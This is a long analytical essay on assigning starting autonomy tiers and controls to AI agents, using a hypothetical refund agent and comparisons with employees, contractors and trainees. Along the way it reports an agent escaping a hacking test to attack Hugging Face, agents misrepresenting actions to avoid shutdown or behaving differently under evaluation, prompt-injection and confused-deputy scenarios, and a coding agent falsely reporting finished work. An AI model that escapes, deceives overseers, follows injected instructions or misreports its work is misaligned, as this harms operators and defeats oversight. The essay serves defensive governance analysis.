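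The Chief AI Officer also has a stake in the decision. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that these officers both ensure compliance and champion the agency's AI strategy. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose job is to promote AI will more readily see a safeguard as an unacceptable impediment. Publishing the waivers helps because outsiders can then question the reasons for them.

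### A commentator's authority ladder

M-25-21 has no separate levels for agents. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, suggests some in an opinion piece from September 2026, FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. The ladder is his own proposal, not government policy:

- **Advisory AI** reads approved information and proposes outputs, and a person remains responsible for acting.
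- **Bounded agents** take reversible actions in tightly limited environments, with short-lived credentials, full logs and approval thresholds.
- **Consequential agents** can, for example, run code in live systems, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial consequences.

Before granting the top level, agencies would need "genuinely independent" capability and security evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and tested incident response plans. Each agent would have an "authority statement" listing its credentials, network reach, data access and the actions it can take without approval. Contracting officers and agency technology chiefs would approve any increase.

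The authority statement is useful whoever sets the tier, since an auditor can compare it with what the agent can actually do. The ladder is less precise, because an agent that issues $50 refunds could fit two tiers. Each refund is a small payment within a tight limit, which suggests a bounded agent. But it also has a financial consequence and the shop can't easily reverse it, so a strict reader would call the agent consequential and require an independent evaluation before it could issue refunds. Tsipursky also doesn't specify who would count as independent.

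He supports his case with the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent escaped from an internal test of its hacking abilities, and an automated campaign took roughly 17,600 actions against the company over several days. Many failed, but the agent kept finding new routes. The incident is a good reason to limit credentials and isolate powerful agents, but it is weaker evidence for having three levels or for setting the boundaries between them where he does.

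NIST is also studying agent security. Tsipursky reports that NIST's May analysis of public comments found broad agreement that agents create new kinds of threat and that security concerns are holding back adoption. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and they don't establish which level an agency should give an agent.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who name their five levels after the user's role, propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. That body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the AI model evaluator METR, or a for-profit company.

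The developer would apply by submitting a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer sets out evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent behaved as claimed, it would get a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the developer could submit a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

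For the refund agent, the supplier might claim L4, where the agent acts by itself but stops for approval before taking consequential actions. The certifier could send the agent a few hundred invented complaints, some written to get it to skip approval. If the agent paid a large refund without approval, it would fail.

Each certificate covers one set of technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment, and a change to either can void it. For example, Feng and colleagues note that adding a tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also void its certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update could get a faster review.

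A certificate would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the starting tier. It caps autonomy without limiting money or data, so the retailer would still have to choose between $50 and $500. The certifier also tests how the agent asks for approval, not how the retailer's employees respond. If they approve everything by reflex, a certified L4 agent in effect runs at L5. Feng and colleagues argue similarly that company safety frameworks may rate an agent as safer because it fails to earn money alone, even though the risk is much the same if one click from a user lets it succeed.

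Certification also poses a practical problem, because a supplier with 500 retail customers has 500 slightly different environments. The supplier could certify one standard configuration, but a shop might void the certificate on the first day by connecting its own stock database.

### Authorization inside the organisation

Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, each deployment gets its own authorization, recorded in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The profile states what one agent system may do in one workflow, so an agent that works in two workflows can have two profiles with different permissions. When several agents work together, the profile covers the whole system, and an agent called by another may use only the permissions that both hold.

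The profile has seven parts: the agent's role and limits, its operating context, its authority, the controls that enforce it, the evidence required, monitoring, and sign-offs. The design, including the agent's initial authority and the evidence it will need, must first be approved by a risk owner and by the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results. Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox. Both owners sign again before the agent goes live, along with security or compliance staff if the risk level requires it. The playbook recommends that first releases have limited permissions and little autonomy.

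The agent needs a new authorization if its scope, context, tools, authority or risk level changes, if its behaviour drifts, or if an incident occurs. The playbook also warns that a sandbox can't fully reproduce live conditions and that an agent may behave deceptively during testing, so the checks continue after the agent passes its tests.

This is the most complete of the proposals, but everyone who signs works for the organisation. The risk owner provides some independence, much as the uninvolved reviewer does in a US agency. The organisation has to decide in advance who settles disagreements between the risk owner and the person running the agent, and that could be an executive who wants the savings. An outside auditor could use the profile to check who approved what and on what evidence. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and gives no evidence that organisations using the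 ACAP have fewer incidents.

### Can an outsider do the job well?

One objection to having an outsider assign the tier is that the outsider doesn't know the setting. A certifier may not know that the retailer's customers often lie about missing parcels, or that the only employee who can judge a large refund works two days a week. Singapore's voluntary framework leaves the assessment to the organisation, and the European Commission has the provider make the first judgement.

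But some questions don't require local knowledge. An outsider can test whether the payment system blocks a refund above the limit, or whether a hidden instruction in a complaint can fool the agent. An outsider may even have an advantage, having seen the same product fail elsewhere. Tsipursky wants standard reports of serious incidents so that one agency can learn from a failure at another. The objection is a good reason not to let a certifier choose the $50 limit, but a certifier can still check that the limit works.

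Outsiders are also slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Annex III duties will start three years and four months later. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An agent's supplier may change the model several times in that period. Certification could cause similar but shorter delays. If a supplier updated its agent four times a year and each review took six weeks (both numbers are invented), an update would be awaiting approval for 24 weeks of the year. Feng and colleagues' own method for measuring autonomy can take five rounds of testing to place an agent at L1, although they suggest starting from the expected level to save time.

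The faster review they propose for minor changes would help, but someone has to decide whether a new model counts as minor. It may be better to use outsiders where delay does the least harm. For example, a regulator can decide once that hiring is a serious use, and that decision will still apply after many models have been replaced. An agent waiting for a certificate could work at a lower tier in the meantime. This fails only when the update fixes a security flaw, because waiting leaves the flaw in place.

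The remaining objection is that the party being assessed may be paying the assessor. Feng and colleagues allow for-profit certifiers but don't discuss who would pay them. If the developer pays and can choose among several certifiers, a strict one will lose customers to a lenient one. Government bodies don't depend on such fees, but they can have interests of their own, as the Chief AI Officers do.

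A paid certifier may have less at stake in any one agent than the supplier selling it or the manager whose budget it helps, so the certifier's conflict of interest isn't a reason to leave the decision entirely to the supplier or manager. To reduce that conflict, a regulator could assign certifiers to applicants, an industry fund could pay the certifiers, and they could publish their refusals so that a developer can't quietly try another certifier. Keeping the tests private makes it harder to build an agent just to pass them. Until such rules exist, a retailer offered a certified agent should ask who paid for the certificate and how many applicants the certifier has turned away.

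## The comparison with employees and contractors

People who write about agents borrow ideas from employment because employers often have to decide how far to trust somebody who has never worked for them. The Cloud Security Alliance's tiers run from Intern to Principal. The World Economic Forum compares onboarding an agent with onboarding an employee, because in both cases the organisation assesses what the newcomer can do, assigns responsibilities, grants access, arranges supervision and adjusts all of this as trust changes.

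Written out as an argument, the comparison is:

1. Organisations give graded access to newcomers whose reliability they don't know.
2. A new agent is a newcomer whose reliability the organisation doesn't know.
3. So the organisation should give a new agent graded access too.

The argument holds only to the extent that agents resemble people in the ways that make graded access work for people. It also depends on what "graded access" means, because government agencies, hospitals and companies that hire contractors each grade access differently.

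### US government posts

US federal agencies rate the risk of a position before they consider who will fill it. The current rule, in eCFR's *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements*, requires the head of an agency to rate positions as high, moderate or low risk, according to the harm each could do to "the efficiency or integrity of the service". High-risk and moderate-risk positions are called "public trust" positions and may involve duties such as law enforcement, public safety or control of financial records. The rule covers work done by contractors' employees as well as by government employees.

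Agencies also rate how badly someone in a post could damage national security, from non-sensitive up to special-sensitive. The Office of Personnel Management's *Position Designation Tool* takes an official through four steps, from the duties in the position description to a final rating. The eCFR requires agencies to use this designation system for national security posts. A critical-sensitive post is automatically rated high-risk, and a noncritical-sensitive one is rated at least moderate-risk. This is similar to the high-water mark that NIST uses for computer systems.

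The official has to judge how much damage misconduct by the holder of the post could do, whoever that turns out to be. The rating then determines how deeply investigators look into the person's background. The government is moving from five levels of investigation to three, which Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* matches to posts roughly as follows:

| New tier | By risk to the public service | By risk to national security |
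|---|---|---|
| Low | Low-risk posts | Non-sensitive posts |
| Moderate | Moderate-risk public trust posts | Noncritical-sensitive posts, including those with access to Secret information |
| High | High-risk public trust posts | Critical-sensitive and special-sensitive posts, including those with access to Top Secret information |

Knouff (2026), OPM's suitability director, warns in the memo *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* that rating a post's risk too low leaves the agency exposed to someone it hasn't checked properly, while rating it too high wastes investigators' time. The average investigation takes 57 days for a moderate-risk post and 82 days for a high-risk one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

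Agencies sometimes let people start work before the full investigation is finished, using a "preliminary determination" based on a quicker check. The rule also lets an employee move into a higher-risk post before the deeper investigation has begun, though the agency should start it within 14 days. A retailer would be unwise to copy that delay for an AI agent, which could make thousands of payments in 14 days.

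The method as a whole differs from the first premise of the argument. A federal agency doesn't give a new accountant a little access and add more as she proves herself. It decides how much evidence the post requires, and a person who meets the requirement can do the job. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to rate the job of paying refunds of any size as high-risk and demand more testing before giving it to an agent. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence at higher tiers, but it isn't a reason to start every agent at the bottom. (Probation is a better reason for that, and the next section covers it.)

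Background checks are poorly suited to AI agents because they may cover criminal and credit history, which an agent doesn't have. Operators can much more easily adopt the practice of rating the post, because the rating depends on duties they know before the agent arrives.

A 2010 *Glossary* for the designation system describes an adjustment for how closely someone supervises the post. OPM still defines three degrees of supervision. Under "close technical supervision", an expert continually reviews the work, and reviews more of it when a difficult assignment is also new to the employee. Under "limited or no supervision", a superior who probably lacks technical expertise occasionally looks at the work. By this standard, a manager who can't read an agent's code isn't supervising it closely, even if she approves every change.

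The government is also replacing its five-yearly reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which checks records regularly while someone is employed. Agencies were supposed to enrol everyone in non-sensitive public trust posts by September 2025. By the quarter that ended in June 2026, they had enrolled about 54%, and the Performance Accountability Council rated progress on the wider goal "Poor". If a government with a dedicated programme falls this far behind, an operator shouldn't assume that monitoring planned for after an agent's launch will be ready on time.

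### Hospital privileges and trainees

Hospitals come closer to grading access itself. Before a US hospital lets a surgeon operate, it checks her licence, training and malpractice history (credentialing), then decides which procedures she may perform (privileging). She might get privileges to remove an appendix and repair a hernia but not to operate with a surgical robot, because she has never trained on one. Other doctors review her training, references and recent cases and make a recommendation to the hospital's governing body, which decides. Neither the surgeon nor a manager who wants a fuller operating schedule can grant the privileges.

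When a surgeon with 20 years of experience changes hospitals, the new hospital grants the privileges her record supports rather than treating her as a trainee. It then watches her first cases more closely, either by having a colleague in the operating room or by reviewing her charts. US hospitals usually call this closer review a "focused professional practice evaluation", and they also use it when established doctors ask for a new privilege.

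The hospital therefore sets the surgeon's action-space using evidence from elsewhere, and adds supervision until it has evidence of its own. A retailer could likewise let the refund agent pay up to $50 from the first day and have an employee read every case for the first month, instead of a weekly sample. If there were many small refunds, the extra staff time would outweigh the delay caused by a draft-only start, but with few refunds it would not. This approach would also produce better evidence than a draft-only start, since the agent would be doing its actual job, with customers who know they are getting paid.

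Trainees don't have a surgeon's record, so many medical schools and hospitals use "entrustable professional activities", an idea that Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced in 2005. Each activity is a unit of work, such as handing over a patient at the end of a shift, that a supervisor can entrust to a trainee who has shown she can do it. Supervisors typically grade each activity on five levels. The last column applies these levels to the refund agent.

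| Level | The trainee | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but doesn't take part | Reads complaints and sees how employees settle them |
| 2 | Does the work with a supervisor present | Proposes a refund and waits for approval |
| 3 | Does the work with a supervisor on call | Pays refunds and asks an employee when a case is unclear |
| 4 | Does the work unsupervised | Pays refunds, and staff audit the log later |
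| 5 | Supervises other trainees | Checks refunds that other agents propose |

A medical trainee can be at level 4 for taking a patient's history and level 2 for putting in a central line. Weber and Taneja's per-skill tiers for agents follow the same principle, and busy doctors manage to apply it even where a mistake may kill someone. But the supervisors who set a trainee's levels have usually watched that trainee with many patients. Nobody has watched a new agent work in its deployment, so the scale can be used to record a starting level, but the evidence for choosing that level has to come from elsewhere.

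Level 3 is hard to apply to agents because it relies on the trainee to know when to call for help. Besides skill, supervisors want to know whether a trainee recognises the limits of her knowledge and tells the truth about what she has done. A confident trainee who never calls may be more dangerous than a less skilled one who does. The retailer can't know on the first day whether its agent will ask for help at the right moments, which is another reason to have the payment system enforce the limit.

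### Contractors

A company usually knows less about a contractor than about its own staff and has less control over how she works, so it can tie her access to the contract. An employee, often called the sponsor, requests her account, explains why she needs it and takes responsibility for it. She can reach only the systems the work requires, and her account expires when the contract does. If the job takes longer than planned, the sponsor has to ask for an extension.

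Companies also sort their suppliers into risk tiers. A payroll processor might have to fill in a long security questionnaire and undergo an audit, while the firm that waters the office plants gets hardly any scrutiny. The tier generally reflects what data the supplier holds, which systems it connects to, and how much trouble its failure would cause. As with government posts, the possible damage determines how much evidence the company asks for.

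The risk a supplier poses depends on its access, not on how harmless its trade sounds. In 2013, attackers stole login details from a refrigeration contractor that worked for Target, the US retailer, and used them to enter Target's network. They then took about 40 million payment card numbers. The contractor didn't need the card data, so its access should have ended well short of the payment systems, and a written rule wouldn't have enforced that limit.

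*Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells agencies to use the same designation system for military, civilian and contractor positions and to record each designation. A contractor in a sensitive job therefore doesn't get a lighter check than an employee in the same job.

Contracts also set out who pays for losses. A contractor may agree to pay for damage she causes, up to a cap, and the client may require her to carry insurance so that she can afford to.

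### Is a vendor's agent a kind of contractor?

The refund agent is more like a contractor than an employee. An outside supplier provides it under a contract and can change or withdraw it. The retailer can adjust the agent's settings but can't retrain it from scratch or see everything it does with customers' data.

The practices used for contractors also fit this agent well. It should have a sponsor, and the World Economic Forum similarly wants named people to define an agent's role, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise consequential actions and approve changes. Its credentials should cover only refunds and expire with the contract. MSD limits scope in the same way by allowing a vendor's agent, by default, to act only within the vendor's own product. The retailer should ask for more evidence from this supplier than from one whose agent only suggests product descriptions.

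The contract needs some terms that a human contractor's wouldn't. *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026), a proposal from PwC's US firm, recommends that agreements with AI vendors cover model updates, data handling and changes in the agent's behaviour. The retailer could, for example, ask for two weeks' notice before the supplier changes the model, and the right to stay on the old version while testing the new one.

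The resemblance is weakest on liability. The agent can't owe anybody money, so the retailer has to recover its losses from the supplier. Software suppliers often cap what they will pay. Suppose the cap is one year's fees, or $12,000, and the agent makes $50,000 of mistaken refunds. The retailer can recover at most $12,000 and loses the other $38,000. It might recover nothing if the supplier can blame a badly written returns policy. The retailer should also check that its own insurance covers payments made by software.

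These figures can help to set the starting tier. If *K* is what the retailer could realistically recover from the supplier and insurers, and *S* is the most it is willing to lose itself, then the total the agent can pay out before anyone checks should be no more than

K + S.

With *K* at $12,000 and *S* at $5,000, the agent should stop for a check after paying $17,000 in refunds. If the supplier would probably contest the claim, the retailer should treat *K* as zero and stop the agent at $5,000. This limit is cautious because it allows for the possibility that every unchecked refund could be wrong, but the retailer doesn't have to guess an error rate for an agent it has never used.

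An agent that the retailer builds on another company's model is partly like an employee and partly like a contractor. The retailer chooses its tools and writes its instructions, as it would for an employee. But that company can still change or retire the model, so the terms about updates matter just as much.

### Differences that weaken the comparison

The most important difference is that an agent has no job to lose and can't be prosecuted. If a shop lets a clerk pay refunds of up to $500, the payment system won't stop her from stealing $400. The shop relies partly on her honesty and partly on her fear of being fired and prosecuted. A $500 limit that works for her is therefore poor evidence that $500 is safe for an agent.

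According to OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026), a rule in force since 30 July 2026 lets OPM remove covered federal employees for serious misconduct committed after they were appointed. OPM can also bar someone from the entire federal government, so they cannot resign and reappear at another agency. The retailer can switch off a bad refund agent, but the same model may return a month later in another supplier's product under a different name.

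Threatening an agent might even backfire. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. People also hide mistakes to keep their jobs, but managers can draw on long experience of how they do it.

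In the agent's favour, it has no debts, no relatives to enrich and no resentment over a missed promotion, so much of what employers look for in a background check is irrelevant. The supplier also has money and a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to build a careful agent. That incentive affects design and testing but does little to stop an individual bad refund.

Model updates also weaken the comparison. Knouff tells federal agencies to accept favourable investigations that another agency has already completed, and to aim to clear qualifying cases within three days. This makes sense because the employee who changes agencies is still the person who was investigated. But an agent can keep its name, login and job while its supplier replaces the underlying model, and PwC warns that the operator may not immediately notice the change in behaviour.

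The comparison can still hold after a model update if the retailer treats the new model as a replacement worker. Contracting firms also send different people to the same job, and clients can ask for notice. But clients can see that a replacement contractor is a different person, whereas an updated agent may look identical. An update matters more once the agent has built up a record than on its first day, when it has none to lose.

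The Australian Signals Directorate notes that AI agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, but this does not distinguish them from employees. People also behave differently in job interviews and when a hospital observes a new clinician's first cases, so employers have never been able to settle how a newcomer would behave unobserved from good behaviour under observation.

### Differences that call for a stricter start

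Copies of an agent share the same faults. Suppose a fraudster invents a story about a lost parcel, and each of a retailer's ten clerks has a 5% chance of believing it. If their judgements are independent, there is about a 60% chance that the story fools none of them, and a chance of roughly one in ten trillion that it fools all ten. If ten copies of an agent do the work instead and respond identically, a story with a 5% chance of fooling the model has a 5% chance of fooling all ten copies, and otherwise fools none.

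The average number fooled is the same, at half a clerk or half a copy. But the worst case is worse with copies, because a fraudster who finds a story that works can use it on one copy after another. The real difference is smaller than in this example, because clerks share the same training and copies of a model don't always respond identically. The World Economic Forum points out that many of an organisation's agents may also share a foundation model, so a single weakness could affect agents doing quite different jobs. The retailer therefore needs a limit on the total that all the copies can pay out, as well as a limit on each copy.

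Sharing faults also has an advantage. If one copy of the agent misreads the returns policy, the retailer can correct all ten at once. The retailer would need to try out ten clerks separately, but it does not need a separate trial for each copy with the same settings and work. Treating every copy as a new employee would be too strict in this respect.

A second reason for caution is that the text an agent reads can redirect it. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent with broad access that installs security patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the privileged IT group and the logs could be evidence of an attack. A busy human technician might do the same, but would be more likely to wonder why someone from another department wanted the logs deleted.

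Criminals trick employees too, so this is a difference of degree. But an employee can normally tell a customer's letter from her manager's instructions, while an agent receives both as text, which makes prompt injection possible. Security specialists call one version of this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted agent with many permissions to do what they couldn't do themselves. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive access and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because every action is recorded under the agent's own identity.

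When federal officials rate a job, they ask how much damage the person holding it could do. An operator rating an agent's job should also ask how much damage anyone who can write to the agent could do. For an agent that handles refunds, that includes every customer, and no background check on the agent or its supplier will reveal which customers are dishonest. An agent that reads text from strangers should start with less power to act on it.

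Speed is the remaining problem. The expected loss before the next check is

r × t × p × L,

where *r* is the number of refunds per day, *t* the number of days between checks, *p* the share of refunds that are wrong, and *L* the loss from each. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, each mistake costs $50, and a supervisor checks the log at the end of every day. A clerk who pays 40 refunds a day would lose the shop $20 on average before the check. An agent that pays 2,000 would lose it $1,000.

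This comparison makes the agent look slightly worse than it is, because paying 2,000 refunds would take 50 clerks, who would also lose $1,000 between them. With ordinary errors, the agent's speed adds to the shop's losses only if it leads the shop to pay more refunds than it otherwise would. The difference is much larger when something goes badly wrong, since a dishonest clerk who paid only false claims could lose the shop $2,000 in a day, while a hijacked agent could lose it $100,000.

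The supervisor would have to check the agent about every ten minutes throughout an eight-hour day to keep its worst case between checks at the clerk's $2,000, and nobody would keep that up for long. The retailer could instead cap total payments or slow the agent down for the first few weeks. Slowing an agent is cheaper than slowing a person because the agent draws no wages while it waits. A starting tier copied from a human job should therefore limit speed and total payments, even if the human job never needed those limits.

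### Is the comparison worth keeping?

The World Economic Forum says its comparison of AI agents to new employees is only structural. It acknowledges that agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and a reputation to protect, and says that governance exists to make up for these gaps. This is a fair reply to the objection that software isn't a person, because an operator can follow the steps of onboarding without assuming that the agent has a conscience.

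But the reply also removes most of the comparison's value for choosing a level. If the reasons for trusting a clerk with $500 don't apply to the agent, the comparison supports having a limit, a supervisor and a named owner, but not any particular amount. The Australian Signals Directorate is more sceptical, cautioning that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents.

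The two documents also disagree about what an agent most resembles. The Forum thinks adopting one is more like introducing a new member of the organisation than installing software. The directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, which organisations should manage within their existing security frameworks. Both views support graded access, because security staff already apply least privilege to software that has never misbehaved. The conclusion of the original argument therefore doesn't depend on comparing agents with people.

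The disagreement affects how an agent's access should change after deployment. If agents are like employees, a good record can earn them more access, as when a company gives a clerk more authority after a good year. But a company doesn't give its payroll program access to the customer database just because the program has worked well, so if agents are like other software, their access should grow only when their tasks do.

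A sensible compromise is to let the task determine what the agent can access and do, and let evidence of its reliability determine how often it has to ask for approval. A refund agent that performs well might then need fewer approvals, but it would still have no reason to see supplier contracts. This is another reason job titles make awkward tiers, since "senior" suggests wider access when the agent may only have earned fewer approval checks.

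PwC tries to keep the workforce comparison while avoiding its faults. It proposes treating agents as "workforce counterparts without treating them as employees". The organisation first works out what its industry's rules allow, then maps its staff levels to tiers of agent access. Each agent gets its own identity and credentials, with access matched to the seniority of the employee it serves. The organisation then narrows that access to suit the task. For example, credentials for a temporary project would expire when the project ends. When one agent calls another, the more restrictive permissions apply, so a junior employee's agent can't gain access by working for a director's agent.

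PwC also adds controls that its clients' employees may not have, including shorter permission windows, continuous monitoring and clearer accountability for whoever deployed the agent. These address several of the differences above. Expiring permissions limit the damage from an agent that has changed since somebody approved it, and the rule for agents that call each other makes the confused deputy problem less severe.

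Seniority is the weak part of the comparison. A director's access reflects years of experience, a reputation and personal responsibility for the results, and her scheduling agent has none of these. If each agent simply took its level from the employee it works for, her agent would rank above a clerk's refund agent, even though only the refund agent can give away money. PwC's own examples show the problem with rank. A hospital executive can't authorise an agent to look at individual patients' records unless the law permits it, while a product manager at a technology company may be able to authorise much more.

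PwC's focus on the task corrects some of this, and an employee's access is a reasonable ceiling for an agent's, as in IMDA's rule of thumb. Aiming to give agents that much access, however, would conflict with least privilege. PwC reports that 85% of its US survey respondents are confident in agents doing at least one task in their daily work, but this measures opinion, and the one task could be as harmless as booking a meeting room. PwC gives no figures on whether agents cause less harm under its scheme.

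The refund agent would be hard to place in the retailer's staff hierarchy. It serves customers, who have no rank there, and it may take over work from clerks, supervisors and an accounts team at the same time. Federal agencies assess a vacant post by writing down its duties and working out the worst that anyone holding the job could do. The retailer would get a clearer answer about the agent's starting trust level by doing the same, while also accounting for the strangers who can send it messages.

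## Should every new agent start at the lowest tier?

Rating a job by the worst that could happen in it may put a new agent on any tier. A popular alternative skips the rating and starts every agent at the bottom. The argument for it is:

1. An agent can be capable without being reliable.
2. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's tests or another customer's experience, transfers poorly to a new deployment.
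3. Trusting an agent too much costs more than trusting it too little.
4. If the first tier turns out to be too low, the operator can raise it later.
5. So every new agent should start at the lowest tier.

In short, the operator knows little about a new agent, and when it knows little, the cautious mistake is the cheaper one.

### Who holds the rule, and how strictly

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* has the strictest rule, starting every new agent on the lowest of four tiers "regardless of test performance". At that tier, the agent can only read and list things, and it has access to just two tools. The system scores the agent's last 50 actions for accuracy, safety and other qualities, and promotes it if the score stays high enough throughout. This is a vendor's design for its own products, and AWS reports no results from using it.

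The Cloud Security Alliance's article on the Agentic Trust Framework implies the same rule without stating it outright. It says that agents must earn trust through their behaviour, and in its one example, an unnamed healthcare IT team started its agent as an Intern. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the article, states the rule directly in his newsletter post *We Built the Most Secure AI Agent We Could*: "Every agent starts as an intern." The framework requires at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so an agent needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal.

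Weber and Taneja start agents lower still, in an observe-only state. A person decides when the agent may begin writing drafts, but Weber and Taneja don't specify how many sessions it should watch first.

An executive at Basware, a finance software company, argues in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that an agent new to a workflow should only make recommendations. But the executive also says that agents differ in where they can "credibly start", and that specialist AI has a head start. Basware sells specialist software, so it has a commercial interest in that exception.

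Government advice is less rigid about the starting point. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy grow in steps and continuous evaluation determines when to expand or reduce them. They don't name a tier where every agent must start.

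Their advice, which is not binding, is stricter about which jobs agents should do at all. They tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out deploying a payroll agent even at the lowest tier. But they also advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, so they seem to expect some agents to go beyond low-risk work.

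Another reason the agencies give for going slowly is that operators and users need time to learn an agent's limits. This applies even to an agent that later proves perfectly reliable, because its users can still give it work it wasn't built for.

### Does the operator really know so little?

A capable agent can be unreliable. While Woodruff was building a system to control agents, one of his coding agents reported that it had finished a job, but the code contained five bugs, so he couldn't rely on the agent's account of what it had done.

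An agent's unreliability matters less when a limit holds regardless of what the agent does, as when the payment system itself rejects refunds above $50. The chance that an agent will be unreliable is therefore a good reason to enforce limits, but it is a reason for the lowest tier only if the operator can't find a limit that would make the agent's mistakes tolerable.

The claim that evidence transfers poorly is partly right. The Australian Signals Directorate says that security evaluations of agents may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. An agent that handles 99% of its supplier's test complaints correctly could do much worse with complaints from the retailer's customers.

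Failures in testing probably predict how an agent will behave in deployment better than successes do. If a hidden instruction fools an agent in the supplier's tests, a similar one will probably fool it in a shop. AWS blocks the release of any version that makes even one unauthorised tool call in a test designed to trick it, but doesn't let any agent skip the lowest tier based on test results.

The claim that evidence transfers poorly from one setting to another also counts against starting low, because an agent's record on the bottom tier may transfer poorly to the next tier. On AWS's lowest tier, all 50 of an agent's good actions would be lookups. Promotion then lets the agent change records, which it has never done there.

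The Cloud Security Alliance's tiers have a similar problem. An Intern can become a Junior only if it has had no critical incidents, but it doesn't have to meet a minimum accuracy. Because an Intern can't change records or send messages, it will have a clean record however poor its judgement is, unless it leaks data or uses too many computing resources. It must also pass a vulnerability assessment and get two people's approval, but its two weeks as an Intern may reveal very little.

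Later tiers produce better evidence, but an agent's good conduct under supervision is still weak evidence of how it will behave without supervision. If an employee checks every refund before the retailer pays it, the agent never has the chance to pay a false claim, so its good record would partly reflect the employee's checks.

### Is caution the cheaper mistake?

Whether caution is cheaper depends on the job. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100 refunds of $50 a day, and the retailer keeps it as a Junior for the minimum four weeks. An employee reviews each proposal at a cost of $3, so the 2,800 reviews cost $8,400. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the savings depend on how often the agent is wrong (these numbers are invented):

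| Share of refunds that are wrong | Losses that reviews prevent | Cost of reviews | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $980 | $8,400 | $7,420 worse off |
| 10% | $9,800 | $8,400 | $1,400 better off |

The retailer doesn't know which row applies to it, which is a good reason to review some refunds, but it could find out from far fewer than 2,800. Reviewing 500 would cost $1,500, and the employee would find about 35 errors if the agent were wrong 10% of the time, or three or four if the rate were 1%. (The next section covers how many cases are needed to support different conclusions.) The calculation favours a short period of review over a long one, at least where each mistake is small.

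A low start also delays the agent's benefits. Woodruff gave his Intern a 13-step sales job based on an invented enquiry. It could read the enquiry, remove private details and research the company on the public web, but it couldn't open notes on past clients, write a reply or draft a proposal. Woodruff considers these limits correct. Keeping it out of the client notes makes sense, but letting it write a draft that a person would check before sending carries much less risk.

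Employees may also work around the restrictions. According to IT-Online, Shiva Varma of the consultancy Gartner said in May 2026 that restricting simple agents too tightly slows delivery and "drives shadow development", in which staff build agents without approval. For example, if an employee gets tired of the retailer's official refund agent and connects her own to the company's systems, nobody has assigned that agent a tier.

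That seems plausible, but Gartner's claim is a consultancy's opinion, reported without data. Varma objects to identical controls for every agent, not to low starts as such. Gartner's lowest level covers agents that summarise documents, and it recommends only light controls for them. Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents. If that happens, many organisations will have started their agents too high.

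### Can the operator correct a low start later?

An agent that starts at a low tier may only observe at first, but after that, people usually have to approve what it proposes. Their review is supposed to prevent harm and produce the record that justifies promoting the agent. It does neither if they approve proposals without reading them.

A Basware executive warns in TechRadar that someone with a few hundred recommendations to handle by lunchtime is just clicking through them. The most direct measurement of this effect is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, in which testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as the number of approval prompts grew.

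Surveys suggest something similar outside the laboratory. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. These figures may be too low, because people don't like to admit carelessness. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so people may stay attentive longer to the requests that matter most.

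People also approve many actions that go beyond the task before they have had time to get tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. They approved those seven 40.3% of the time.

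Some of these approvals were harmless. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and the figure falls to about 32% without that action. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which wasn't part of the task. No real files were at stake, and the study took only about 11 minutes, so it shows that early approvals can be unreliable, but not that they get worse over time.

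Asking people less often may not be enough to fix this. Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but still approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them.

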